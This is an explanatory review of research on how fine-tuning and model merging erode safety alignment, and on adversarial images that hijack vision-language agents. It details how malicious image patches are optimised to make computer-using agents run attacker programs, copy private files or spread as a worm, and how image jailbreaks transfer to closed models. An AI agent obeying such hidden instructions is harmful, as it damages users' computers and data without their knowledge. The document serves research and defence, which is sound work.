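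In *Model merging and safety alignment* (2024), Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, including Torr, Bibi and Ghanem, tested several popular methods for merging models and found that they passed on a model's lack of safety along with its expertise. The team proposed generating synthetic examples for both safety and the expert subject, so that merging methods that use data to decide how to combine the weights can preserve safety as another skill.

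Outside studies also found that an ordinary merge can weaken safety. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) blended instruction-trained models with the pretrained models they came from. As the pretrained model's share grew, scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, moved towards that model's level. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, staying between 60% and 62% for one of the models. The merge therefore affected the models' behaviour more than their knowledge. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes naively merged models giving borderline answers instead of openly harmful ones, a failure that a toxicity filter can miss.

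Merging can also make models safer. In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues added the weight changes from safety training to expert models, which became safer and stayed useful. *SafeMERGE* describes a more selective method that merges in layers from a safe model only where fine-tuning has moved a layer away from safe behaviour. Kim's running average is also a merge with the original model.

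Merging can lower performance on the customer's task. Alssum and colleagues tried MagMax, which compares the weight changes from safety training with those from training on the customer's task and keeps the larger change for each weight. On clean maths data, MagMax cut the harm rate from 66% to 16%, while DER cut it to 0.5%. After training on the programming data, the merged model solved 14.6% of test problems, compared with 20.7% for ordinary fine-tuning.

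### Whether the loss is avoidable

Kim and colleagues say that safety problems in fine-tuning are largely avoidable. In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) derive limits on how well a model can do on both safety and a new task. The limits depend on how similar the safety data is to the original, how much the contexts of the safety and task data overlap, and the shape of the safety loss around the model's weights.

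If a customer's data doesn't overlap with the safety data, as when it contains only maths problems, a large enough model can learn to solve them and still refuse to help build a bomb. The better training settings that Kim found could help in this case. But if the customer's data contains answers to requests that the safety data teaches the model to refuse, no set of weights can fit both. Alssum's tests with harmful data, where A-GEM's harm rate on maths rose from 0.9% to 16.6%, are closer to this second case.

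*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) finds that the directions in weight space that improve a task tend to conflict with those that preserve safety, so fine-tuning is likely to weaken safety somewhat if nobody intervenes, even when the data is harmless. It also finds that a single example is enough to estimate the safety direction at each step, so correcting the conflict need not take much computation. The conflict is evidence that careless training isn't the only cause of safety loss, but it doesn't make the loss inevitable, since A-GEM and similar methods can remove the part of the task gradient that conflicts with safety.

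Fine-tuning can also improve the average safety loss even though the model now helps with some harmful requests it used to refuse. This may happen if, for example, the model becomes slightly safer on 950 harmful requests and much less safe on another 50. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proposes limiting the share of requests on which safety gets worse, instead of limiting the average loss. It reports better task performance and fewer such failures than with standard weighted or constrained training.

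Most of these experiments used models with between one and eight billion parameters, far smaller than current commercial systems. The defences also depend on a provider controlling the fine-tuning. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can leave out the safety examples, averaging and gradient corrections, and as Eiras and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can stop them from training the model on harmful data.

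## 2025: image patches that hijack computer-using agents

An operating-system (OS) agent is a vision-language model that controls a computer. It reads screenshots and then clicks, types or runs code to carry out a user's request. An altered image that fools a chatbot produces bad text, but one that fools an agent can make it damage files or open a dangerous website. The user may have asked for something harmless and never noticed the attacker's image.

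In *MIP against Agent* (2025), Aichberger, Paren and colleagues altered part of a screen so that an agent would write a program chosen by the attacker. They call the altered area a malicious image patch (MIP). Lukas Aichberger was at Johannes Kepler University Linz and Oxford, and his co-authors, including Torr, Yarin Gal and Bibi, were at Oxford.

### Earlier hijacks of models that use tools

In 2023, Bailey, Ong and colleagues from Harvard, Cambridge and Berkeley had already used images to make a model write commands. In *Image Hijacks*, they imagined an assistant that reads private data and acts by writing commands for other software to run. They attacked LLaVA, whose weights are public. One attack made it recommend a download from a malware site, and another made it write a command that would email the user's request to the attacker.

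The first attack succeeded only if the model's reply matched the target sentence exactly. The second succeeded only if the model produced a valid email command containing the user's full text. None of the test requests had been used to develop the attacks.

| What the attacker controls | Malware link | Email command |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image, changes up to 8/255 | 99% | 73% |
| Whole image, changes up to 16/255 | 99% | 90% |
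| Patch in a fixed place, 7% of the image | 95% | 4% |
| Patch in a fixed place, 20% of the image | 100% | 92% |
| Patch in a random place, 51% of the image | 98% | 0% |
| Patch in a random place, 80% of the image | 99% | 36% |
| Typed text only | 13.5% | 0% |

The email command was harder because the model had to copy a different request into it each time. Both attacks were also much harder when the patch's position was unknown. The score for typed text was low partly because the test was strict, as most replies contained the malware sentence followed by a few wrong tokens.

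Bailey and colleagues gave the image directly to the model. Their assistant was hypothetical, so they judged only the text of the commands. A working OS agent takes its own screenshots and processes them before passing them to the model.

### How an agent turns a screenshot into actions

The agents that Aichberger and colleagues attacked repeat three steps:

1. A screen parser finds the text, buttons and icons in a screenshot. It draws numbered boxes around them and lists what each one is and where it is.
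2. The VLM receives the screenshot with its boxes, shrunk to fit the model's input. It also receives the parser's list, the user's request, standing instructions and a record of earlier steps. It then writes a plan and the next actions.
3. The action interface finds the commands in the VLM's reply and runs them.

The interface in these agents could run any Python code, as well as ready-made functions for the mouse and keyboard. Anyone who could dictate the VLM's reply could therefore make the computer do almost anything the user could do.

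The attacker controls only one region of the screen, such as the picture in a social media post. Pixel values must be whole numbers, so rounding removes a change of 0.4 when the computer stores the image. Shrinking the screenshot also weakens the attack. If the agent halves the height and width, each new pixel might be the average of four old ones, so brightening one old pixel by 4 levels would brighten the new one by only 1.

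The parser causes more problems for the attacker. If it draws a box across the patch, the box would cover some of the altered pixels. The alterations might also make the parser detect an icon that isn't there, which would change the boxes and the list that the VLM receives. And the attacker can't use PGD to optimise through the parser, because it provides no gradient.

### Fitting the attack to the screen

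Let $s$ be the original screenshot, $s'$ the version with the parser's boxes, $p$ all the text that the VLM receives, $q$ the shrinking step and $y$ the attacker's program. The attack looks for pixel changes δ that solve

$$\min_{\delta}\; L\big(f(p,\; q(s'+\delta)),\; y\big) \quad \text{such that} \quad g(s+\delta)=g(s),$$

where $f$ is the VLM, $g$ is the parser and the loss $L$ measures how unlikely the VLM is to write $y$. The changes must also be whole numbers within the budget, and zero outside the patch.

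Aichberger and colleagues first chose a region with no boxes in it. They ran the parser before the optimisation and treated its output as fixed, so that PGD could work on the screenshot with the boxes already drawn. They also replaced the agent's shrinking step with an approximation that has a gradient. After each update, the algorithm applied PGD's usual clipping, removed any change outside the patch and rounded the rest to whole numbers.

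At regular intervals, it reran the real parser to check that no box had appeared in the patch. If one had, it would have gone back to the last valid version and tried a different direction, but this never happened in the experiments.

The optimisation stopped when every token in the attacker's program had a probability above 99%. One wrong token spoils the match, and at exactly 99% per token, a model that samples its reply would write a 52-token program correctly only 59% of the time.

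### The two programs and the test

The experiments used Windows Agent Arena, Microsoft's test environment for agents that operate Windows. The VLMs came from Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision series, whose weights are public. One patch was part of a desktop background and covered about a seventh of the screen. The other was a picture in a post on the social network Bluesky and covered about a ninth.

The ℓ∞ budget was 25/255, about three times the usual figure for image classifiers. On the desktop, the limit shrank towards the edges to make the patch harder to see, so it averaged about 3/255.

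Aichberger and colleagues tested two malicious programs. One, 33 tokens long, opened a terminal and started an endless loop that filled a file with junk. The other, 52 tokens long, opened a pornographic website. The patch encoded the whole program, so the agent did not have to work out how to do the harm. Both programs contained several actions, although the agent's standing instructions allowed only one per step.

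The team used 12 ordinary requests to optimise the patches and 12 others to test them, such as setting a timer or drawing a red circle. Each setting also had 12 screens for optimisation and 12 for testing, but the test screens differed little from those used for optimisation. On the desktop only the icons moved, and they never covered the patch. On Bluesky the patch was always in the first post, and only the posts below it changed.

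An attack counted as successful only if the VLM's whole reply matched the program exactly. This test is strict, but it doesn't measure what happened to the computer afterwards.

### From one screen to many

A patch optimised for one request on one screen always worked on that pair. With new requests on the same screen, it worked in 31% to 66% of samples at temperature 1, where the model picks each token at random according to its predicted probabilities. At temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, the range was 57% to 100%. The patch never worked on new screens.

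Optimising one patch over all 144 combinations of request and screen solved most of this problem. This took 20,000 steps for the desktop and 28,000 for Bluesky, compared with at most 600 and 3,000 for a single combination. The table gives success rates at temperature 1.

| Setting and program | Requests and screens used in optimisation | New requests and screens | New requests and screens, different parser |
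|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop, junk file | 93% | 89% | 36% |
| Desktop, website | 93% | 90% | 24% |
| Bluesky, junk file | 90% | 75% | 29% |
| Bluesky, website | 92% | 84% | 71% |

At temperature 0, all four patches succeeded every time on new requests and screens with the original parser. With a different parser, which finds other elements and describes them differently, they succeeded 40% to 98% of the time, so an attacker who knows the VLM but not the parser still has a fair chance. Optimising the patches over several parsers might raise the success rate, but the team did not test this.

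An agent may also come across a patch in the middle of a task. In another test, the agent started from an empty desktop and had to summarise the latest content on the social media site. It usually reached the site within ten steps, and the researchers then placed the patch on each of their saved screens. On new screens at temperature 1, the patch for the junk-file program worked 45% of the time and the one for the website 38%. These rates are about half those in the table, so the record of earlier steps, the new request or both seem to have weakened the attack.

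### Three models hijacked, a fourth unaffected

The team next optimised one desktop patch for three VLMs at once: the pretrained and instruction-trained versions of the 11-billion-parameter model, and the instruction-trained version of the 90-billion-parameter model. The optimisation took about 74,000 steps. On new requests and screens, the patch succeeded in 93% to 96% of samples at temperature 1 on all three models.

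The patch never worked on the fourth model, the pretrained version of the 90-billion-parameter model. Although this model is closely related to the ones the patch did hijack, the patch made it only slightly more likely to output the malicious program. Bailey's team had found the same pattern in 2023, when an image optimised for two models succeeded 99.8% and 80.6% of the time on them but never on a third.

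Aichberger and colleagues argue that even a success rate of one in a million could compromise hundreds of computers if agents become as popular as chatbots. But that rate can't apply equally to everyone, because an agent built on a model that the patch doesn't cover may be completely safe from it. The risk depends on how many people run agents built on the open models the attacker has prepared for.

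### Similar patches on live web pages

*AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a later study by another team, traced the attack through to its effects on the computer. The team optimised patches for five open models and placed them on web pages that the agents visited during harmless tasks. The models, programs and pages differed from those in the Oxford experiments, and the patch measured 700 by 500 pixels, with a slightly larger budget of about 32/255.

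The researchers tested each model on 120 cases, combining 15 attacks, such as copying a private key or stopping a service, with two kinds of web page and four harmless tasks.

| Model | VLM wrote the target text | Software accepted the target action | Attack had its intended effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
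| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All five | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

Aguvis often wrote malformed commands, EvoCUA kept inspecting the page without acting, and UI-TARS clicked in the wrong places. In one successful attack, the agent copied the file the attacker wanted and then went back to the user's task, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong.

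The first column is closest to what Aichberger's team measured, and the last shows how much such a figure can overstate the harm. The gap between the two columns might be smaller for the Oxford patches, because each encoded a complete program in the agent's own format. Liu and colleagues call the first measure an offline test in one place and an online result in another, so part of the drop may be due to the switch from saved screenshots to live pages. But all their harmless tasks already required the agent to open a terminal, which may have made the attacks easier.

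The patch's position also mattered. In one test, a patch produced the target text in 11 of 12 attempts at its original position and in none of 96 attempts at eight shifted positions. Wallpaper stays in place, but a picture on a web page moves when someone scrolls or resizes the window. Bailey's results suggest that an attacker could optimise a patch for many positions, though the patch would need to be much larger.

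### The worm scenario

Aichberger and colleagues describe how a patch could spread by itself. When an agent sees the picture on social media, the program in the patch makes the agent share the post. Other people's agents then see the picture and share it again. Such a patch would be a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another without human help.

They describe this possibility as, to their knowledge, the first demonstration of an OS agent worm, but leave a systematic study to future work. Bibi's website lists the work as "demonstrating AI worms". The experiments showed that a picture in a post can make an agent write a harmful program, which is one part of a worm. They did not include a program that shares a post, and no patch passed from one agent to another.

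A worm spreads only if each hijacked agent hijacks more than one other on average. Suppose each shared post reaches ten agents, one in ten of them uses a model that the patch covers, and the attack works half the time. Each hijacked agent would hijack 0.5 others on average, and the worm would die out. If each post reached 100 agents, the average would be 5 and the worm would spread quickly. Of these three quantities, the experiments measured only the success rate, and only with the patch in the first post. The patch would also have to survive any resizing and compression the platform applies each time someone shares the picture.

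Xiangming Gu and colleagues had reported in 2024 that one altered image could spread harmful behaviour through a network of agents. But they altered the whole image and gave it to the agents directly, which avoids most of these obstacles.

### What the press reported

Scientific American's *The New Frontier of AI Hacking* covered the work for a general audience in September 2025. It opens with someone whose celebrity wallpaper makes their agent download a file and black out the screen. The article reports that nobody knew of any such attack outside a laboratory, that people who don't use an agent are not at risk, and that agents built on open models are the most vulnerable.

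Other parts of the magazine article go further than the experiments. Gal told the magazine that an altered picture could make a computer retweet the picture and send out the user's passwords, but the team tested neither action. The article also describes the hidden message as a command to share personal data. The paper's abstract uses data theft as an example, whereas a March 2025 summary by Aichberger and colleagues uses sending an agent to a malicious website, which is closer to what they tested. Stealing a file might be no harder to encode than opening a website, because the program would be the same for every user, but this is an assumption.

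Scientific American also reported that a "tiny patch" worked as long as it was somewhere in view, and that the command survived resizing and compression. In the paper, the patches covered a ninth to a seventh of the screen and stayed in the positions the attacker had optimised them for. The optimisation allowed for resizing, but the paper contains no compression test, and Aichberger and colleagues list recompressing the screenshot as a possible defence. Live Science's *AI could use online images as a backdoor into your computer* ran the same text under a headline that called the study "alarming".

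### Defences without tests

Aichberger and colleagues suggest several defences but tested none of them. One is a separate checker that sees the user's request and the proposed action but not the screen, so the patch can't affect it directly. It should easily reject an endless loop when the user asked for a timer, but it would have more trouble with a harmful website when the user asked the agent to browse the web. The attacker writes the proposed action and might word it to mislead the checker, so a fair test would need an adaptive attack.

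A simpler safeguard would be to have the action interface enforce the limit of one action per step, which would have blocked both programs in the experiments. But because the interface accepts any Python code, an attacker could try to cause harm with a single command.

Another suggested defence is to crop, blur or recompress each screenshot before the VLM receives it. This could also make the agent worse at reading small text and finding buttons. In the group's 2017 work on segmentation, such changes gave much less protection once the attacker accounted for them. Bailey's team tested their own attacks against random noise and JPEG compression, and the patches designed to work in any position withstood high levels of both without being optimised for it.

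Bibi told Scientific American that developers could retrain models on stronger patches, a form of adversarial training. Liu and colleagues propose adding checks before an agent opens a terminal, copies files or stops a service, but did not test these either. Until better defences exist, Aichberger and colleagues advise people to avoid OS agents or run them only in virtual machines that hold no sensitive data.

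### The 2025 grants

Two grants in 2025 supported further work on these problems. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, awarded the first to *The Safety of Operating Systems AI Agents: Formulations, Evaluations, and Certification*, a project led by Bibi, Torr and Adam Mahdi. Bibi announced the grant in April and put its value at about $250,000. It was one of 20 awards from 451 applications. The scheme offered seed grants of up to £200,000 for research on protecting the infrastructure and social systems that use AI, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*.

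The second, worth about $260,000, came from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in December. It pays for *Improving VLM Attack Transferability*, a project that runs until June 2027, and much of the money will buy access to leading commercial models. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded funding to investigate hidden attacks on AI systems*, Alasdair Paren, who co-wrote the patch paper, says that poor transfer makes these attacks "largely infeasible against closed frontier systems for now". The project will investigate whether this is a weakness of current attacks or a fundamental limit. The team is also exploring attacks that use sounds people can't hear.

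## 2024 to 2026: whether image attacks work on models the attacker cannot inspect

Aichberger and colleagues optimised one patch on three models, and it failed on a closely related fourth. This is a serious obstacle to attacking a commercial model whose weights are private. Adversarial images often transfer between image classifiers, but two studies in 2024 found almost no transfer between vision-language models. Papers from 2025 and 2026 nevertheless report high success rates against commercial vision-language models. These results conflict mostly because the teams were trying to make the models do different things.

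### Why an image that fools one classifier often fools another

*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the research on transfer, most of it on classifiers. Five of the twelve authors, including Torr, were in the Torr Vision Group. Transfer is usually measured by the fooling rate. If 100 altered images fool one network and 60 of those also fool another, the rate is 60%.

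The survey describes several explanations. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that photographs contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the label. Two classifiers trained on similar photographs learn to rely on the same patterns, so an attacker who alters a pattern misleads both. Florian Tramèr and colleagues had given a geometric explanation in 2017, in which the images that fool a network form continuous regions and the regions of different networks overlap. The more independent directions lead into one network's region, the more likely some of them also lead into another's.

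An attack can also fit the first network too closely. Attackers reduce this by randomly resizing and padding the image at each step, which makes the attack a little weaker on the first network but much stronger on others. They can also attack several networks at once.

Transferring an attack from one network to another is much harder when the attacker wants one particular wrong label. Almost any harmful change to the image can make a network stop answering "cat", but an attack aimed at "toaster" has to produce that same answer in both networks. A VLM's reply can be far more specific than a label, and Gu and colleagues described transfer between large multimodal models as "still very limited".

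Researchers still had reasons to expect image attacks to transfer more widely between VLMs. Many VLMs use the same few image encoders, especially CLIP. Attackers with full access to a VLM could already craft images that made it give harmful replies. Andy Zou and colleagues had also shown in 2023 that text optimised on open language models could jailbreak closed ones, although Nicholas Meade and colleagues later questioned how reliably such text transfers.

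### Forty open models and almost no transfer

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) used images to try to get harmful answers from more than 40 VLMs with public weights, including 18 they had built themselves. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and how useful each reply was. The attacks were not limited to small perturbations, so each pixel value could take any of its 256 levels.

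They first attacked 30 VLMs one at a time. Each image succeeded within 500 steps on the model it was made for, but had little or no effect on any other. It made no difference whether the two models shared an image encoder or a language model, or whether the language model had gone through safety training.

Attacking several classifiers together usually improves transfer to other models, so the team optimised one image against each of three groups of eight VLMs. Each image worked on all eight models in its group and on none outside it. Surprisingly, attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one.

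Attacks transferred only between very closely related models. Four of the VLMs had started from identical weights, but three had been trained on extra data. An image made on the model without the extra data raised the harm score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model it was made for. Another image partly transferred to later versions of the same model, but the effect faded as training continued. After three passes through the data instead of one, the model's harm score was about 40%, not far above the 30% it scored without an attack.

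One small change in training completely prevented transfer. Some developers train the connector, the small network between the image encoder and the language model, on its own before training it together with the language model. Others train both together from the start. An image made on a model trained jointly from the start had no effect on its counterpart whose connector had first been trained alone. Schaeffer's team took this as a sign that the connector matters a great deal for transfer.

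When they attacked eight close relatives of a target model together, the score on the target was near the maximum, except for the model with the separately trained connector. Few attackers will have eight close relatives of a leading commercial model. But a company that lightly retrains a public VLM and keeps the new weights private may be more exposed than one that trains its own model.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggested that images may give an attacker too much freedom. A typical text attack chooses from about 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings, while a 512 by 512 colour image has about 10¹⁹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, so an optimiser can find an image that works on eight models but not on a ninth. The number of possible images can't be the whole explanation, though. If each colour value can change by at most 8/255, a 224 by 224 photograph still has roughly 10¹⁸⁵⁰⁰⁰ permitted versions, and attacks within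 that limit do transfer between classifiers.

### An earlier claim of transfer

Zhenxing Niu and colleagues had reported earlier in 2024 that their image jailbreaks transferred to several open VLMs. Schaeffer's team found reasons to doubt this. Niu's team had counted any reply that didn't begin with a stock refusal as a success, even nonsense, and had not reported how often the models complied without an attack.

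The reported success rate on the first LLaVA model was about 25%, roughly what Schaeffer's team measured for similar models with no attack at all. When the team typed one of the published example requests into LLaVA without an image, the model gave almost the same harmful answer. Many of the differences between Niu's experimental conditions were about 5 percentage points, but Schaeffer's team saw scores vary by 10 points from random sampling alone.

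### Models that turn images into tokens

All the models in Schaeffer's main tests attach an image encoder to an existing language model. Meta's Chameleon models are instead trained on images and text together from the start and convert each image into 1,024 tokens from a fixed vocabulary. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) tested whether attack images transfer better from a model of this kind. They also sought harmful answers and set no limit on the changes to the image. A judge model from JailbreakBench, a public test set, classified each reply as safe or unsafe.

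Their headline result is a 72.5% success rate on Chameleon-7B, using one image for many requests. But the step that turns an image into tokens has no usable gradient, so the team attacked a modified copy of the model. The next table shows how two versions of the attack, using a separate image for each of 80 requests, performed on the original model and on other models.

| Attack | Chameleon-7B, modified | Chameleon-7B, original | Chameleon-30B | LLaVA-1.6 |
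|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.5% | 0% | 8.8% |
| Images, first version | 70.0% | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| Images, second version | 71.3% | 47.5% | 0% | 10.0% |

The first version gives little evidence about transfer because its images failed even on the original Chameleon-7B. The second is a fairer test because its images worked for nearly half the requests on that model. They worked for none on Chameleon-30B, and on LLaVA-1.6 one more request succeeded than with no attack.

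Chameleon-30B is also a difficult target. It refused 98.8% of the harmful requests without any attack, and Rando and colleagues note that Chameleon models often refuse harmless requests too. The comparison is clearer on LLaVA, where a text attack optimised on Chameleon-7B raised the rate of unsafe replies from 8.8% to 41.3%, so the poor transfer was specific to images.

### Why attacks on internal vectors don't transfer

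*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains the failures by distinguishing changes to a model's input from changes to the numbers inside it. Suppose two networks give the same answer to every input. The first stores its intermediate result as two numbers, $(a, b)$, and the second stores them in the opposite order, $(b, a)$. The final step of each network reads $a$.

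An altered input has the same effect on both networks because they compute the same function. But if an attacker adds 1 to the first stored number in the first network, $a$ changes and so does the answer. The same change in the second network alters $b$, which the final step does not use.

Real models store thousands of numbers. If the second network's internal vectors are a random rotation of the first's, the strongest internal attack on the first keeps only a share $R = \cos\theta$ of its effect on the second. Here θ is the angle between the direction that the first network reads and the rotated version of that direction. With $H$ dimensions, the average size of this share is

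$$\mathbb{E}|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}.$$

For 4,096 dimensions, it is about 1.2%, and half the time the effect goes in the wrong direction. The chance of keeping even a tenth of the effect is less than three in a billion.

The team found the same pattern in trained models. They altered either the images given to ten similar classifiers or the vectors in the classifiers' inner layers. The altered images transferred well, but the internal changes rarely did. Soft prompts mostly failed to transfer between unrelated language models but did transfer between 13 versions of one Llama model that the team had fine-tuned in different ways. On a scale where 1 means two models' internal vectors point the same way, these versions scored above 0.9 and unrelated models below 0.05.

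Gupta and colleagues argue that the real input to a VLM built around a language model is text, not the picture, so the theory does not predict that image attacks will transfer. An image reaches the language model as vectors that match no word, much like a soft prompt. In their tests on VLMs with connectors, no two models represented images similarly just after the connector. When they skipped the image encoder and connector and altered the vectors passed to the language model, the attack transferred. An outsider can't do this to a commercial service, which accepts only the picture.

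These measurements support Schaeffer's suspicion about the connector, but the comparison with soft prompts has limits. Classifiers also convert pictures into internal vectors that differ from one network to the next, yet altered pictures still transfer between them. The theory doesn't directly explain Rando's result either, because Chameleon has no such connector. Gupta's team suggest that the two Chameleon models represent images differently, but they did not test this.

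### Choosing what a closed model sees

Attacks with a less demanding aim have done much better. In 2023 Yinpeng Dong and colleagues altered pictures so that Google's Bard described them wrongly, and succeeded 22% of the time. In 2025 Zhaoyi Li and colleagues altered pictures to make a model describe a chosen target picture instead. They reported that their method, M-Attack, succeeded more than 90% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1, with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. They measured success by using a language model to compare the description of the altered picture with a description of the target picture.

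In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that M-Attack was much less effective on newer models. Their own method, O-Attack, has the same aim and also keeps its changes to the image within an ℓ∞ budget.

| Closed model | M-Attack | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 77.2% |
| Claude 4.6 | 42.8% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 38.2% | 80.9% |
| Average of ten closed models | 36.2% | 77.1% |

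Both methods used the same three public CLIP encoders to make their images, and O-Attack sent no queries to the closed models while making them. The advance was smaller than the table suggests. O-Attack beat the best of six earlier methods by 11.6 points on the ten closed models, so that earlier method must have reached about 65%.

Another earlier method, FOA-Attack, scored 44.0% with the same encoders. Jia and colleagues have since extended it to match small regions of the two pictures as well as the whole, and to vary the brightness and colour balance during optimisation so that the result depends less on any one encoder.

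All these attacks alter a photograph until public image encoders represent it much as they represent the target picture. The two toy networks show why this might also work on a model the attacker cannot inspect. Suppose the first network stores a dog photograph as (3, 1). If an attacker alters a cat photograph until the first network also stores it as (3, 1), the second network will store both as (1, 3). The attacker doesn't need to know the order in which the second network stores the numbers, because the two photographs match in either network.

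Real encoders agree only approximately, and they probably agree best on ordinary photographs, which make up most of their training data. An attack that imitates the internal vector of a real photograph produces the kind of vector on which models tend to agree. A jailbreak image with no limit on its pixels can produce vectors unlike those of any photograph, and these may affect different models in unrelated ways. This would explain both sets of results, but neither side has tested it directly.

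Nie and colleagues offer some indirect support. They compared the representations in CLIP and two open VLMs using a similarity measure that ignores rotations. The representations matched across several late layers, sometimes more closely before the last layer than at it. O-Attack therefore uses several layers, where earlier attacks mostly used only the last. It also favours changes that work consistently across encoders and across varied versions of the image.

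### How much of the disagreement remains

The next table compares the main results. For the first three studies, it shows only models that the attackers had not used to make the image.

| Study | Aim | Limit on changes | What counted as success | Target | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Harmful answer | None | Claude 3 Opus scored the reply as harmful and useful | Unrelated open VLMs | Little or none |
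| Rando and colleagues | Harmful answer | None | A judge model found the reply unsafe | LLaVA-1.6 | 10.0% (8.8% with no attack) |
| Aichberger and colleagues | Exact command | 25/255, in one patch | The reply matched the program exactly | Llama 3.2 90B Vision | None |
| Nie and colleagues | Chosen description | An ℓ∞ budget | The reply fitted the target picture | Ten closed models | 77.1% |

Schaeffer's and Rando's teams could change the pixels as much as they liked, which should have made their task easier, so limits on the image can't explain why the jailbreaks failed.

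Differences between the target models don't explain it either. According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, Yunqing Zhao and colleagues used CLIP and another public model to make images that transferred to LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, also with the aim of choosing the model's reply. Rando's jailbreak images had little effect on the later LLaVA-1.6. If both kinds of attack had transferred equally well, the older open models should not have been harder targets than the newest closed ones.

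The CroPA transfer rates of Luo's and Mittal's teams are not comparable because the teams used different tests for success, and the choice of test can change the rate a lot. Requiring an exact match to a whole program is stricter than either team's test.

But the failed attacks were not close to succeeding, even by measures that would detect partial progress. Aichberger's patch made the fourth model only slightly more likely to produce the malicious program. Schaeffer's team also measured how likely each model was to give the harmful reply, and found no transfer to unrelated models by that measure either.

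The studies are consistent when attacks with different aims are considered separately. An attacker can often choose what a closed model reports seeing, but in Schaeffer's and Rando's experiments, images rarely made an unfamiliar model give harmful answers. The group's own *Red Teaming GPT-4V* had similarly reported in 2024 that visual jailbreaks transferred less well than text ones.

The methods also differ between the two aims. Attacks on descriptions match pictures in image encoders, whereas the jailbreaks and patches optimise the final reply through a whole VLM. So nobody yet knows whether harmful answers are inherently harder to transfer or whether the usual way of making those images limits transfer.

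An attacker who controls how a model describes an image can still do damage. Nie's team got unsafe images past content moderation, which only requires making the system misjudge the picture. They also found that letting models reason for longer was not a reliable defence and could make the attack stronger. But an attacker who makes a model mistake one picture for another gains roughly what they would by showing it the second picture. A model that refuses a harmful request accompanied by the second picture will probably also refuse when it mistakes the first for the second.

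### What the Oxford project could settle

Alasdair Paren's view that image attacks are largely infeasible against closed frontier systems "for now" fits the evidence on attacks meant to produce harmful answers or exact commands. It is too strong for attacks meant to make a model give a description the attacker chose, which have worked on several of the leading closed models of 2026.

Paren also told the University of Oxford that adversarial images are far harder to detect and counter than malicious text, the main target of current defences. If he is right, attacks that transfer better between models would leave developers with few ready protections. The Oxford transfer project will test whether harmless-looking pictures on websites, in advertisements or in social media posts can carry hidden instructions to different agents.

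The project will also examine whether the limit on transfer is fundamental. A fundamental limit could mean that no single image works on many different models. Schaeffer's experiments count against this, because in each group, a single image worked on all eight models. The harder problem for an attacker is finding such an image without access to the target.

One useful experiment would vary the aim and the method separately. Researchers could hold constant the photographs, the ℓ∞ budget (16/255), the public models used to make the images, and the versions of several closed models being attacked. They would pursue all four aims (a wrong description, a chosen description, a harmful answer and an exact command) both by matching pictures in image encoders and by optimising the reply through whole VLMs. People who didn't know which image a model had received would judge the replies. Researchers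 would also test the unaltered photographs, and the same photographs with random noise of equal size, to measure how often the models fail without an attack.

If the images optimised through whole VLMs failed even to cause wrong descriptions, the likely problem would be the method. If they changed descriptions but not refusals, the likely problem would be the aim of the attack. Even if every attack failed, a better one might still succeed, so researchers would need a further test to tell whether the limit was temporary.

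The company that owns a closed model could run that test. It would first optimise an image on its own model and a group of public ones together, to check that a single image can work on all of them. It would then optimise images on public models alone, using larger and more varied groups of, for example, 8, 16 and 32. If success on the closed model rose with group size, attackers would mainly need more models and computation. If it stayed at zero across many kinds of model and attack, a deeper limit would become more plausible. Schaeffer's team saw both patterns on a small scale. Going from one model to eight did not improve transfer to unrelated VLMs, but it greatly improved transfer to most closely related ones.
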